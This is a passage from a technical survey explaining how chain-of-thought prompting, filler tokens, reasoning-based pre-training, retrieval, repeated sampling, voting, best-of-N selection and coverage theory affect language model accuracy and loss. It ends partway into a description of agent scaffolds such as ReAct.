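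- When each sample showed a cluster of closely linked variables, writing intermediate variables made the estimates much more accurate. The models could choose useful intermediate variables themselves, while writing irrelevant ones did not help.
- When each sample showed nearly all the variables, writing intermediate ones made almost no difference.
- When the clusters did not match the real links, the models failed to learn relationships that they could chain together.

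When two variables had often appeared together in clustered training data, direct estimates were almost perfect and steps were unnecessary. The fallback towards overall frequencies was clearest in models trained on mismatched clusters. Models trained on the correct clusters fell back much less, so the value of 0.41 in the garden example is an extreme case. The theorem does not explain the fallback, because it predicts equal probabilities for all values instead of overall frequencies. The experiments used simple worlds without natural language.

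### Extra computation or better steering

A chain of thought gives the model more tokens to compute over and lets it use the results it has written as new input. The prompt that produces the chain may also steer the model towards more careful text. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by removing some of them.

Wei and colleagues tested two variants of their chain-of-thought prompt on GSM8K. In one, the model wrote only dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. In the other, it gave its reasoning after the answer. Both scored about the same as prompting with examples that contained no reasoning. These results suggested that neither extra tokens alone nor a reminder of relevant knowledge explained the gain, and that the model needed to use its written steps to produce the answer.

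Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) later showed that dots can be useful. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, they trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list of digit groups add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots between the list and the answer, but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, so different positions can add up different pairs of items.

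Dots cannot replace written steps in general. The model processes all the dots in parallel and never feeds a result from one back into its bottom layer. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with a polynomial number of dots can solve only problems in TC⁰, although the dots probably let it solve more of them. Their models learned to use dots only when the training data included written chains whose steps did not depend on one another. At the time, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on common benchmarks.

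Some newer models do gain from filler text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between question and answer in tests of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither model had been through reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought reasoning. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

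Brauer and colleagues also examined the networks' internal states. In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared across the filler positions in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as in a direct answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Computation over filler therefore looked more like a single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation. To check whether the answer depended on these states, the researchers copied them from one problem into another. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other problem's answer.

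The opposite test keeps the instruction and removes the reasoning before the answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the final answer immediately and then justify it. The justification comes too late to affect the answer, but the instruction to justify it is already in the prompt. Accuracy was higher than with an ordinary request for a direct answer in 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 28.7% on AMC 8, a school mathematics competition.

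This is good evidence of steering, but the average relative improvement of 15.6% overstates the effect. Many models started from very low scores, so an increase from 1.4% to 2.9% on a harder competition counts as a doubling. The instruction also adds a few tokens, which might serve as filler when they follow the question.

On GSM8K, the largest gain among the ten open models was 2.2 percentage points, and four models got worse. Wei and colleagues found something similar when the reasoning came after the answer, although they used worked examples instead of an instruction. The sentence Kojima and colleagues tested added 30 points on the same benchmark. The models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the gain on such problems comes from the written steps.

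### Where the prompt adds little

Writing out steps should help most when an answer depends on intermediate results. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found that the large gains were on mathematics and logic. Its review of more than 100 earlier papers found the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, answering directly was almost as accurate as using chain of thought, unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic operations more accurately, and a dedicated symbolic solver did this better still.

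When a question only requires recalling a fact, the chain has few intermediate results to carry forward. Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 64.6% when they asked the model to think step by step.

The prompt also adds little when the model would write the steps anyway. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, all since replaced by newer ones, on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per condition. Among the five models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps instead of a direct answer raised average accuracy by up to 13.5%. It also made answers less consistent. Gemini Pro 1.5, for example, answered noticeably fewer questions correctly all 25 times.

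Many of these models already wrote short chains of thought without being asked, and Meincke and colleagues report that explicitly asking these models to reason had little impact. For the three models trained to reason before answering, the request changed average accuracy by +2.9%, +3.1% and −3.3%, while responses took 20% to 80% longer.

The steps still matter. These small effects come from comparing two conditions in which the model reasons, and removing the reasoning has a much larger effect. In tests by Sin and colleagues, Qwen3.5 27B solved 46.7% of GSM8K problems when it had to answer directly. PaLM, a much older model, had solved 56.9% in 2022 with eight worked examples in its prompt.

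## When reasoning or retrieval does lower next-token loss

Chain-of-thought prompting leaves perplexity unchanged because the evaluator scores the test text without letting the model reason about it. Reasoning and retrieval can lower perplexity when the model uses them to predict that text. Researchers have trained models to write a "thought" before each token, a passage of reasoning that makes the token easier to predict. They have also built models that look up related passages in a database.

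### Scoring a text with thoughts

To score one token this way, the evaluator samples several thoughts from the model, giving it only the preceding text. After each thought, the evaluator records the probability the model assigns to the true next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average of these probabilities. This average is a sampled estimate of the sum over chains, with the next token in place of the answer.

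Suppose a model gives the true token a probability of 0.1 without thinking, which is a loss of 2.303 nats. It then samples four separate thoughts, after which the token's probability is 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively. These probabilities average 0.4, so the loss with thoughts is 0.916 nats. Averaging the four losses instead would give 1.335 nats. The average of the losses is never lower than the loss computed from the average probability.

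The averaged probabilities still sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so the result is a proper cross-entropy. But it can't be compared with ordinary perplexity, because it also depends on the prompt and on the number and length of the thoughts. One model could score better than another just by generating longer thoughts.

The procedure also takes far more compute than an ordinary evaluation, which scores all the tokens of a short text in a single pass. With 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, the model may have to generate 32,768 tokens to score one token, or about 33 million to score a text of 1,000 tokens.

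### Training models to think before a token

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train such thoughts on ordinary text. They continued training Mistral 7B, a base model, on web pages rich in mathematics. The model wrote a short thought after every token, and a small added network set how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought and how much to give the direct one. This mixing was necessary because untrained thoughts make predictions worse. Training made a thought more likely if it raised the probability of the next few true tokens by more than the average thought at that position did.

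After this training, the model's accuracy when answering directly rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, although it had not trained on either benchmark. Longer thoughts gave larger gains.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use much longer thoughts and a reward that measures their benefit directly. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The program picks one random token in a document and gives the model the text before it.
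2. The model writes 16 different thoughts about what should come next.
3. For each thought, the program computes the log-probability that the model gives to the true token after reading the thought.
4. A slowly updated copy of the model predicts the same token without a thought. After each training step, the copy's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the current model's.
5. The reward is the log-probability with the thought minus the log-probability without it. A thought that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 earns log 3, or 1.10, and one that lowers the probability earns a negative reward.
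6. The program compares each reward with the average for the group, then makes the better thoughts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The copy has to lag behind the model. If it always matched the model, the rewards would shrink towards zero, and if it never changed, the model would outperform it too easily. The update changes the weights only through the thought tokens, with no separate training on the text itself.

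The reward for a thought, averaged over the possible next tokens, equals the reduction in cross-entropy relative to the copy. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also prove that averaging the probabilities over many thoughts lowers the loss by at least the average reward. The reason is the same as in the example above, where averaging the probabilities first gave the lower loss.

RLP also improved task scores. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on a billion tokens of general text raised its average over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary next-token training on the same text reached only 30.9%. In another comparison, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, ordinary training used 35 times as much text to match the computation RLP used to generate thoughts. It reached 38.0%, against 43.4% for RLP. In a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the overall average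 from 42.8% to 61.3%, but scores on two of the four mathematics benchmarks fell.

### Rewarding a correct guess

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), a method by Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), also has the model reason about the next token, but it rewards a correct guess instead of a higher probability. The model reads the start of a text, writes a chain of thought and guesses one continuation, usually a single token. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the beginning of the true continuation and ends at one of its token boundaries, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

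Dong and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, already a reasoning model, on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. They used a smaller model to find and remove tokens that were easy to predict. For the test, they sorted tokens from 200 other samples by the entropy of the original model's prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain. The table shows the percentage of tokens each version predicted correctly.

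| Version | Easy (entropy above 0.5) | Medium (above 1.0) | Hard (above 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The original model was far less accurate when it reasoned before predicting. Rewording the prompt raised its accuracy in a separate test, but only to 6%. After training, reasoning first was three to four percentage points more accurate than direct prediction in every category.

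These figures measure accuracy, and higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower loss. If one token follows a passage 60% of the time and another 40%, the best policy under this reward is to always guess the first. As a probability distribution, that policy would have an infinite loss whenever the second token appeared, while predicting the true probabilities gives an average loss of 0.673 nats. RPT therefore shows that reasoning can improve next-token accuracy, but not that it lowers perplexity.

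The model's score on 200 questions with checkable answers rose from 51.2% to 56.3% after RPT. Further reinforcement learning on similar questions raised it to 58.3%, while the original model reached 52.7% with the same extra training. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

Dong and colleagues also gave the original model ordinary next-token training on the same mathematical text, which directly minimises loss on that text. Its score on the 200 questions nevertheless fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 13.0%. One likely reason is that published solutions contain none of the long reasoning that the model had learned to write.

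### Which tokens benefit

Reasoning does little to help a model predict most tokens. For example, a good model already predicts "ing" after "the person is run-". Zelikman and colleagues found that thoughts improved prediction only a little on average, but disproportionately on difficult tokens. Thoughts seemed to help most where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In one passage about making magnesium nitride, the model began to write out the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen in its thought, which helped it predict that the text would go on to describe heating the metal.

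Training on C4, a broader collection of web pages, raised GSM8K accuracy to 8.1%, compared with 10.9% for training on mathematical pages. This fits the researchers' expectation that technical text contains more tokens worth thinking about.

RPT shows a similar pattern in relative terms. Its accuracy was about 8% higher than direct prediction on easy tokens and 16% higher on hard ones. Even the "easy" category leaves out tokens the model predicts with near certainty, so the gain over a whole text would probably be smaller.

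### Thoughts that make a reference answer more probable

The same idea works for whole answers. Reinforcement learning on reasoning usually uses a program to check the final answer, but these programs handle free text badly. If the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", a simple checker will reject "Quantum physics is not deterministic".

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, replace the checker with the model's own probabilities. The model writes several solutions s₁, …, s_M to a question q, each leading to an answer. The reward for an answer a, when the reference answer is a*, is

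R(a) = Σⱼ p(a|q, sⱼ) p(a*|q, sⱼ) / Σⱼ p(a|q, sⱼ).

This is a weighted average of the reference answer's probability across solutions, where each solution's weight is proportional to the probability it gives the answer *a*. Suppose the reference answer is 14 and there are two solutions. After the first, the model gives 14 a probability of 0.8 and 13 a probability of 0.2. After the second, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The reward is 0.65/0.9 = 0.72 for answering 14 and 0.25/1.1 = 0.23 for answering 13. The wrong answer gets some reward because each solution gives both answers some probability.

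In this example the model answers 14 with probability 0.45 and 13 with probability 0.55, so its expected reward is 0.45, which equals the reference answer's probability averaged over the two solutions. Xiao and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general. Raising the expected reward on a question therefore lowers the loss on its reference answer, provided the evaluator includes the reasoning when measuring that loss.

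They trained two Qwen3 base models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. This reward gave a higher average score than any other single reward they tested, including a rule-based checker and a separate model that judged answers. When they trained on mathematics, where rules work well, it roughly matched the rule-based checker.

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related reward to creative writing. The reward grows with the number of reasoning steps that both contain a word of reconsideration, such as "wait" or "but", and make a reference response more probable. Each further such step adds less, to discourage padding. A second reward is based on ranking the model's attempts by how probable the reference response is after each one.

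The average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 18.5 to 41.0. This gain is weaker evidence than the mathematics results because language models graded the writing. The model also trained on 20,000 example reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, so the reward may not explain the whole gain. Both methods target the probability of chosen answers, which differs from perplexity on ordinary text.

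### Retrieval

Reasoning gives a model more computation but no outside information, so the loss still can't fall below the entropy of the text. Retrieved passages do add information, so they can lower that limit. If the database contains the test text, the model may be able to copy the right tokens.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of this kind called RETRO. It divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, a search program finds similar passages in the database, along with the text that followed them, and the model uses these to predict the next chunk. Every prediction depends only on earlier text and on passages retrieved with it, so the evaluator can compute loss in the usual way. One search through two trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds and covers a whole chunk, so retrieval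 takes far less time per token than generating long thoughts.

In one experiment, they trained an ordinary transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then froze its weights and trained only the parts added to read retrieved passages. The table shows perplexity on the test articles with different retrieval databases. MassiveText is a large mixture of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and code.

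| Database | Size in tokens | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original transformer) | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 1% of MassiveText | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| All of MassiveText | 1,792 billion | 3.92 |

All the versions with retrieval have the same weights, so they differ only in the database. Wikipedia helped more than a mixed sample over four times its size, presumably because its passages were more relevant. The 3.92 figure is partly an artefact, because MassiveText still contained some of the test text even after the researchers tried to remove duplicates. But copying can't explain all the benefit, because RETRO also had lower loss on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the researchers collected the database.

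The size of the gain depended on whether the database held useful text. On most test sets from the Pile, a varied collection of texts, a RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters beat models with 178 billion and 280 billion. On two of the sets, mathematics exercises and technical support chats, it did little or no better than an ordinary model of similar size. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that the search found no helpful passages for these two. The gain was also slight on summaries of news articles, where the model's input already included the article.

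### The same models without the enhancement

In these cases the evaluator measures the model together with its thoughts or its database. For RETRO, Borgeaud and colleagues froze the original transformer's weights, so an evaluator who switched retrieval off would measure exactly the original perplexity and see no improvement.

The equivalent test for RLP is less clear. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on WikiText-103 fell from 5.83 to 4.48, but they do not say whether the model wrote thoughts during the measurement. They credit the thoughts for the improvement, which suggests that the model did write them. If it did not, the training also improved the model's predictions without thoughts, so ordinary perplexity fell.

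*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) aims for the second outcome. It trains a model with thoughts in stages of increasing difficulty, then uses reinforcement learning in the last stage to return it to next-token prediction without thought tokens. Any improvement in prediction that remained after this stage would be in the weights, so it would lower ordinary perplexity too.

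## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A model that samples its output can give different answers to the same question. A program can collect many answers and submit one, without changing the model's weights or loss. This helps only if at least one answer is correct and the program can identify it.

### One success in k attempts

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts is correct with probability

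1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a correct answer has probability p = 0.01 of appearing in each attempt, 100 attempts will produce it at least once 63% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 299 attempts. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over all the problems in a benchmark. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows that, for a single problem, this probability is at most kp and at least 1 − exp(−kp). While kp is small, doubling the number of attempts therefore nearly doubles the chance of success without changing the loss. Doubling p through training would help about as much, but it would also lower the total loss on that answer by 0.69 nats.

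Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a finite number of attempts. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. There are 252 possible sets of 5 attempts, and 56 of those sets contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

This method works only for k up to the number of attempts made. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem do not in general determine pass@k for k greater than n, however many problems the benchmark contains. For example, a model that fails a problem in all 100 attempts might be unable to solve it, or might have a success rate of one in 1,000, in which case it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts.

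### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that were mostly small for the time. The table shows some of their results. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, CodeContests of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite of real bugs to fix in software projects. Pythia is a family of open research models.

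| Model | Benchmark | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per bug. Repeated sampling could also solve more bugs for less money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. With the same total computation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more mathematics problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

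The Pythia result on MATH probably overstates what the model could do, because the evaluation checked only the final answer. If the answer is 37, a program that prints random whole numbers from 1 to 100 has a 63% chance of printing it within 100 tries. A correct guess is much less likely on CodeContests, where the answer is a working program, and the Pythia models never succeeded there.

In these experiments, pass@k often rose slowly as the number of attempts grew by several orders of magnitude, because problems differ in difficulty. If every problem had the same success rate, pass@k would rise quickly towards 100%. For example, a model that solves every problem in a benchmark 10% of the time would solve practically all of them given 100 attempts at each. A model that solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half 0.01% of the time also has an average success rate of about 10%,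 but with 100 attempts at each problem it would solve just over half of them.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts a proof by Schaeffer and colleagues that if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.5, each halving of that share takes four times as many attempts. Problems with a success rate of zero remain unsolved no matter how many attempts the model makes.

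Pass@k can also reveal differences that don't show up in a single attempt. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) treats each doubling of k as making the benchmark one step easier, and fits scores jointly across model scales and values of k. This fit generally predicted ordinary accuracy at held-out scales better than a baseline did, although the paper's main method did better still.

### Majority voting

A user usually needs one answer and often has no way to check a hundred. In that case, the program can submit the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. With enough samples, this will be the answer with the highest total probability across all the chains of thought that lead to it.

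Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time, and we sample many answers and choose the most common one. If no wrong answer has a probability above 5%, voting this way raises accuracy from 30% to nearly 100%. But if one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, voting lowers accuracy from the same 30% to nearly zero, even though ten samples would include at least one correct answer 97% of the time.

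Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting levels off at the share of problems where the model's most common answer is correct. They measured the gap between voting and pass@k on published samples from older Llama models. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was right 77% of the time with one sample and 87% with voting, while at least one of 10,000 samples was correct on every problem. On 500 problems from MATH, a 1-billion-parameter model scored about 27% with one sample and 45% with voting, while at least one of 256 samples was correct on 88% of problems. Voting gained little after about 64 samples.

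On more than half of the MATH problems that the vote got right, most of the smaller model's sampled answers were wrong. The wrong answers were scattered, so the correct one still got the most votes.

Bay and Yearick also calculate how much repeated attempts contribute to an estimate of a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. Attempts at the same problem share its difficulty, so their results are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, then n attempts per problem are worth only

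n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the data from Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at each problem were worth about two. An evaluator who wants a better estimate of accuracy should therefore add problems instead of attempts.

The general advice to stop sampling early applies to voting and to estimating accuracy, but more samples can keep helping when a reliable checker is available.

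### Best-of-N and the quality of the checker

In best-of-N sampling, the program draws N answers, scores each one and submits the highest-scoring one. With a perfect checker, the method's success rate equals pass@N. Proof-checking software comes close to a perfect checker for formal mathematics, and test suites are a less reliable one for code. For most other tasks, developers use a reward model, a network trained to rate answers.

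Davidson and colleagues estimate that using a verifier to choose among 100 solutions improved results on a mathematics benchmark at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training computation would have. Producing each answer this way took about 200 times as much computation.

A poor checker limits what sampling can achieve. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts all of these but also 2% of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 samples it will accept about 10 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so an accepted answer chosen at random is right only a third of the time. Drawing 100,000 samples doesn't change that proportion. With a reward model, more samples can even make the chosen answer worse, because a wrong answer is more likely to turn up with a very high score.

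Brown and colleagues tested majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. When they increased the number of samples per problem on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from choosing a correct answer on 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

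A better checker would have had valid reasoning to detect. The researchers read 105 of this model's chains of thought that reached a correct answer on GSM8K, and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. The reasoning was valid even on most of the problems that the model rarely solved, so the correct answers were not mainly lucky guesses.

They also found faults in the automatic tests for code. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Of the 122 CodeContests problems they checked, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Repeated sampling can benefit from such faults because each extra attempt is another chance to pass an unreliable test.

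All the attempts in these experiments were independent, whereas a scaffold can also use the results of earlier attempts to direct later ones.

### The coverage profile

Sampling works only if the model gives good answers enough probability to be found. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how this depends on pre-training in *The Coverage Principle*. Let p(y|x) be the probability of a complete response y to a prompt x in the training data, and q(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. They define the coverage profile as

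Cov_N = P[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N ],

where the prompt and response are drawn from the data. It is the probability that the data's probability for a response exceeds the model's by a factor of N or more. Lower values are better, because the coverage profile counts the responses that the model fails to cover. Brown and colleagues use the word "coverage" for pass@k, for which higher values are better.

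The coverage profile and the loss both depend on log(p/q). The mean of this quantity over the data is the KL divergence, while Cov_N is the probability that it is at least log N. Cov_N therefore measures the tail of the distribution instead of its mean, so a model can have a low KL divergence but poor coverage (a high Cov_N).

In an invented example, each problem in a set has one correct response, and the data always give that response. The loss then equals the KL divergence. Model A assigns the correct response a probability of 5% on every problem. Model B assigns it a probability of nearly 100% on 90% of the problems, but only two in a billion on the rest.

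| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per response | 3.0 nats | 2.0 nats |
| pass@1 | 5% | 90% |
| pass@100 | 99.4% | 90% |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 0.1 |

Model B has the lower loss and is far better with one attempt. Model A is better with 100 attempts, because all its correct responses are likely enough to appear in that many samples. The coverage profile at N = 100 shows this advantage, but the models' average losses do not.

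Chen and colleagues prove two results that connect the coverage profile to best-of-N with a perfect checker. Both use a version of Cov that compares the model with a reference policy, such as one that always answers correctly, instead of with the data.

- **Good coverage is sufficient.** If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and the program draws at least 2M log(1/δ) samples, its success rate is at most Cov_M + δ below the reference policy's. With M = 100 and δ = 0.01, this takes 922 samples. For Model B, the guaranteed shortfall is at most 11 percentage points, and the true one is 10.
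- **Good coverage is necessary in the worst case.** For any model and any N of at least 2, there is some task on which best-of-N falls short of the reference policy by at least half of Cov_2N. On a particular task, a model with poor coverage may still do well.

The data need not always be correct. If they are correct 10% of the time and Cov_(N/10) relative to the data is ε, the shortfall relative to a correct policy is about 10ε.

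### How many samples a given loss implies

A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. For N greater than e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

Every uncovered response has a log-ratio of at least log N, so together these responses add at least Cov_N × log N to the mean log-ratio. The remaining responses can have negative log-ratios, but they can lower the mean by at most Cov_N. The KL divergence is therefore at least Cov_N × (log N − 1), which rearranges to the bound.

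To keep the shortfall down to ε, we can set the bound equal to ε and solve for N. Ignoring constant factors, this gives

N ≈ exp(KL/ε).

With a KL divergence of 2 nats per response and ε = 0.2, N is exp(10), or about 22,000 samples. Solving the bound exactly multiplies N by e, to about 60,000.

This formula uses the KL divergence for the whole response, which generally grows with length. If a response is ten times longer and the divergence per token stays the same, the total is 20 nats. The formula then gives exp(100), or about 10⁴³ samples, which is useless as a prediction.

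Chen and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact for a worst-case pair of distributions, so no general bound based on KL divergence alone can be much tighter. For Model B at N = 100, the bound allows Cov_N up to 0.55, while the true value is 0.1. Real models also succeed with far fewer samples than the formula implies, which suggests that next-token training gives them better coverage than their loss guarantees.

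### Why training can cover more than its loss suggests

A model can have good coverage even when its loss is infinite. Suppose the data contain one response 99.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. A training set of 100 examples will probably contain only the common response. A model that fits this set perfectly gives the rare response zero probability, so its KL divergence from the data is infinite. But its coverage profile is only 0.001 for every N above 1, because the rare response makes up 0.1% of the data.

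The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* extends this to general models trained to maximise the probability of their training data, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy. It bounds Cov_N by the sum of two terms:

- One term reflects how precisely the training data determine the model's probabilities. It shrinks in proportion to 1/log N, so the guarantee improves as the sampling budget grows.
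- The other term reflects responses about which the training data contain too little information, such as the rare one in the example.

Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the response. The proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. If a model gives a training response less than 1/N of its true probability, its loss on that response is at least log N nats higher than the true distribution's. A model that did this on many responses could not have the lowest training loss.

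An experiment supports the claim about length. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers of intermediate points. About 5% of the graphs required a rule that the models could not learn from the examples they had. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the path, while the coverage profile stayed the same. On the graphs that required the rule, a longer path contains more choices that the model gets wrong, and each one adds to the KL divergence. But these graphs can add no more to the coverage profile than their share of the data, about 5%, however long the paths are.

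The main theorem assumes that training finds the best model of its kind. Chen and colleagues also analysed stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting weights in steps, for a simplified class of language models. The trained model's coverage can get worse as responses get longer, but rescaling each step by the size of the gradient removes this dependence on length. They suggest that Adam, a common optimiser that rescales its steps in a similar way, may have the same benefit, but describe this as speculative.

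### When lower loss meant worse coverage

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on a task where reducing the loss eventually harmed coverage. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data used only one of them. One rule determined that path on 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule determined it on the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the model couldn't learn to extract it.

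The KL divergence fell throughout training. The coverage profile improved until roughly halfway through, when the model had learned both rules about equally well, then got worse as the model increasingly favoured the common rule. Across checkpoints, the two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large N.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model cannot distinguish the two kinds of graph and always outputs one of the two paths given by the rules. The table compares a model that gives each path equal probability with one whose probabilities match the proportions in the data.

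| Measure | Probabilities of 50% and 50% | Probabilities of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats |
| pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |

Changing the model's probabilities from equal to the proportions in the data halves the KL divergence and makes the first attempt more likely to succeed. But it makes success within eight attempts less likely, because the model now often misses the path on the rarer graphs. A developer who plans to sample many answers, or to train the model further on its own successes, might therefore prefer the checkpoint with the higher loss.

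To find such a checkpoint, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament. For every pair of checkpoints, the evaluator counts how often each one gives a real response at least N times as much probability as the other does. A checkpoint's score is the highest rate at which any rival beats it by that margin, and the checkpoint with the lowest score wins. In the simplified example with N = 4, the 90/10 model gives the correct path less than a quarter as much probability as the 50/50 model does on 10% of the graphs. The 50/50 model never loses by that margin, so it wins. In the experiment, checkpoints selected by the tournament had better pass@N than those selected for the lowest KL divergence.

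This evidence comes from one artificial task designed to create a conflict between loss and coverage. It shows that the conflict is possible, but not how often it arises in large models trained on ordinary text.

### What the theory assumes

Nobody can measure the coverage profile directly for ordinary text because, like the KL divergence, it depends on the true probability of each response in the data, which is unknown. The tournament avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints only with one another. Distillation does allow direct measurement, because the model learns from a teacher model whose probabilities are available.

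The theory also treats the training data as separate pairs of prompts and responses, although real pre-training text is not divided this way. It assumes that the prompts in later tasks come from the same distribution as those in training. The main theorem also assumes that some setting of the model's weights would reproduce the data distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues relax this last assumption in some of their other results, including the tournament guarantee.

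They prove theorems about best-of-N sampling but not about reinforcement learning. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning can fail when the base model has poor coverage, and other researchers use pass@k to compare models before and after this training. The minimum coverage that reinforcement learning requires is unknown.

The coverage profile can also be too strict, because it compares complete responses. A model might reliably reach the right answer but word its reasoning in ways that are rare in the data. It would then give the data's responses very little probability, and its coverage would look poor. For tasks where only the answer matters, Chen and colleagues define a version that compares the total probabilities of the final answers. This version is never higher than the original and can be much lower.

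## Scaffolds and tools

An agent scaffold lets the model act, shows it the result and prompts it for another action. The weights stay the same, but the model makes its later predictions with information it did not have at the start. When a program draws independent answers, by contrast, the model can't use the result of one attempt in another.

### One turn of the loop

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, in which the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a shop's software overcharges for discounted orders. Each turn of the loop goes as follows:

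1. The program puts together the model's input, which consists of general instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request and the history of earlier turns.
2. The model writes some reasoning, then proposes an action in a format that the program can recognise, such as a command to run the shop's tests.
3. The program runs the command, usually in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage.
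4. The program adds the output to the history. In this case, it shows that a test expected a total of 90 and got 110.
5. If the history is getting too long for the model to read, the program shortens it by deleting the oldest turns or replacing them with a summary.
6. The loop starts again, unless the model has submitted an answer or used up its budget.

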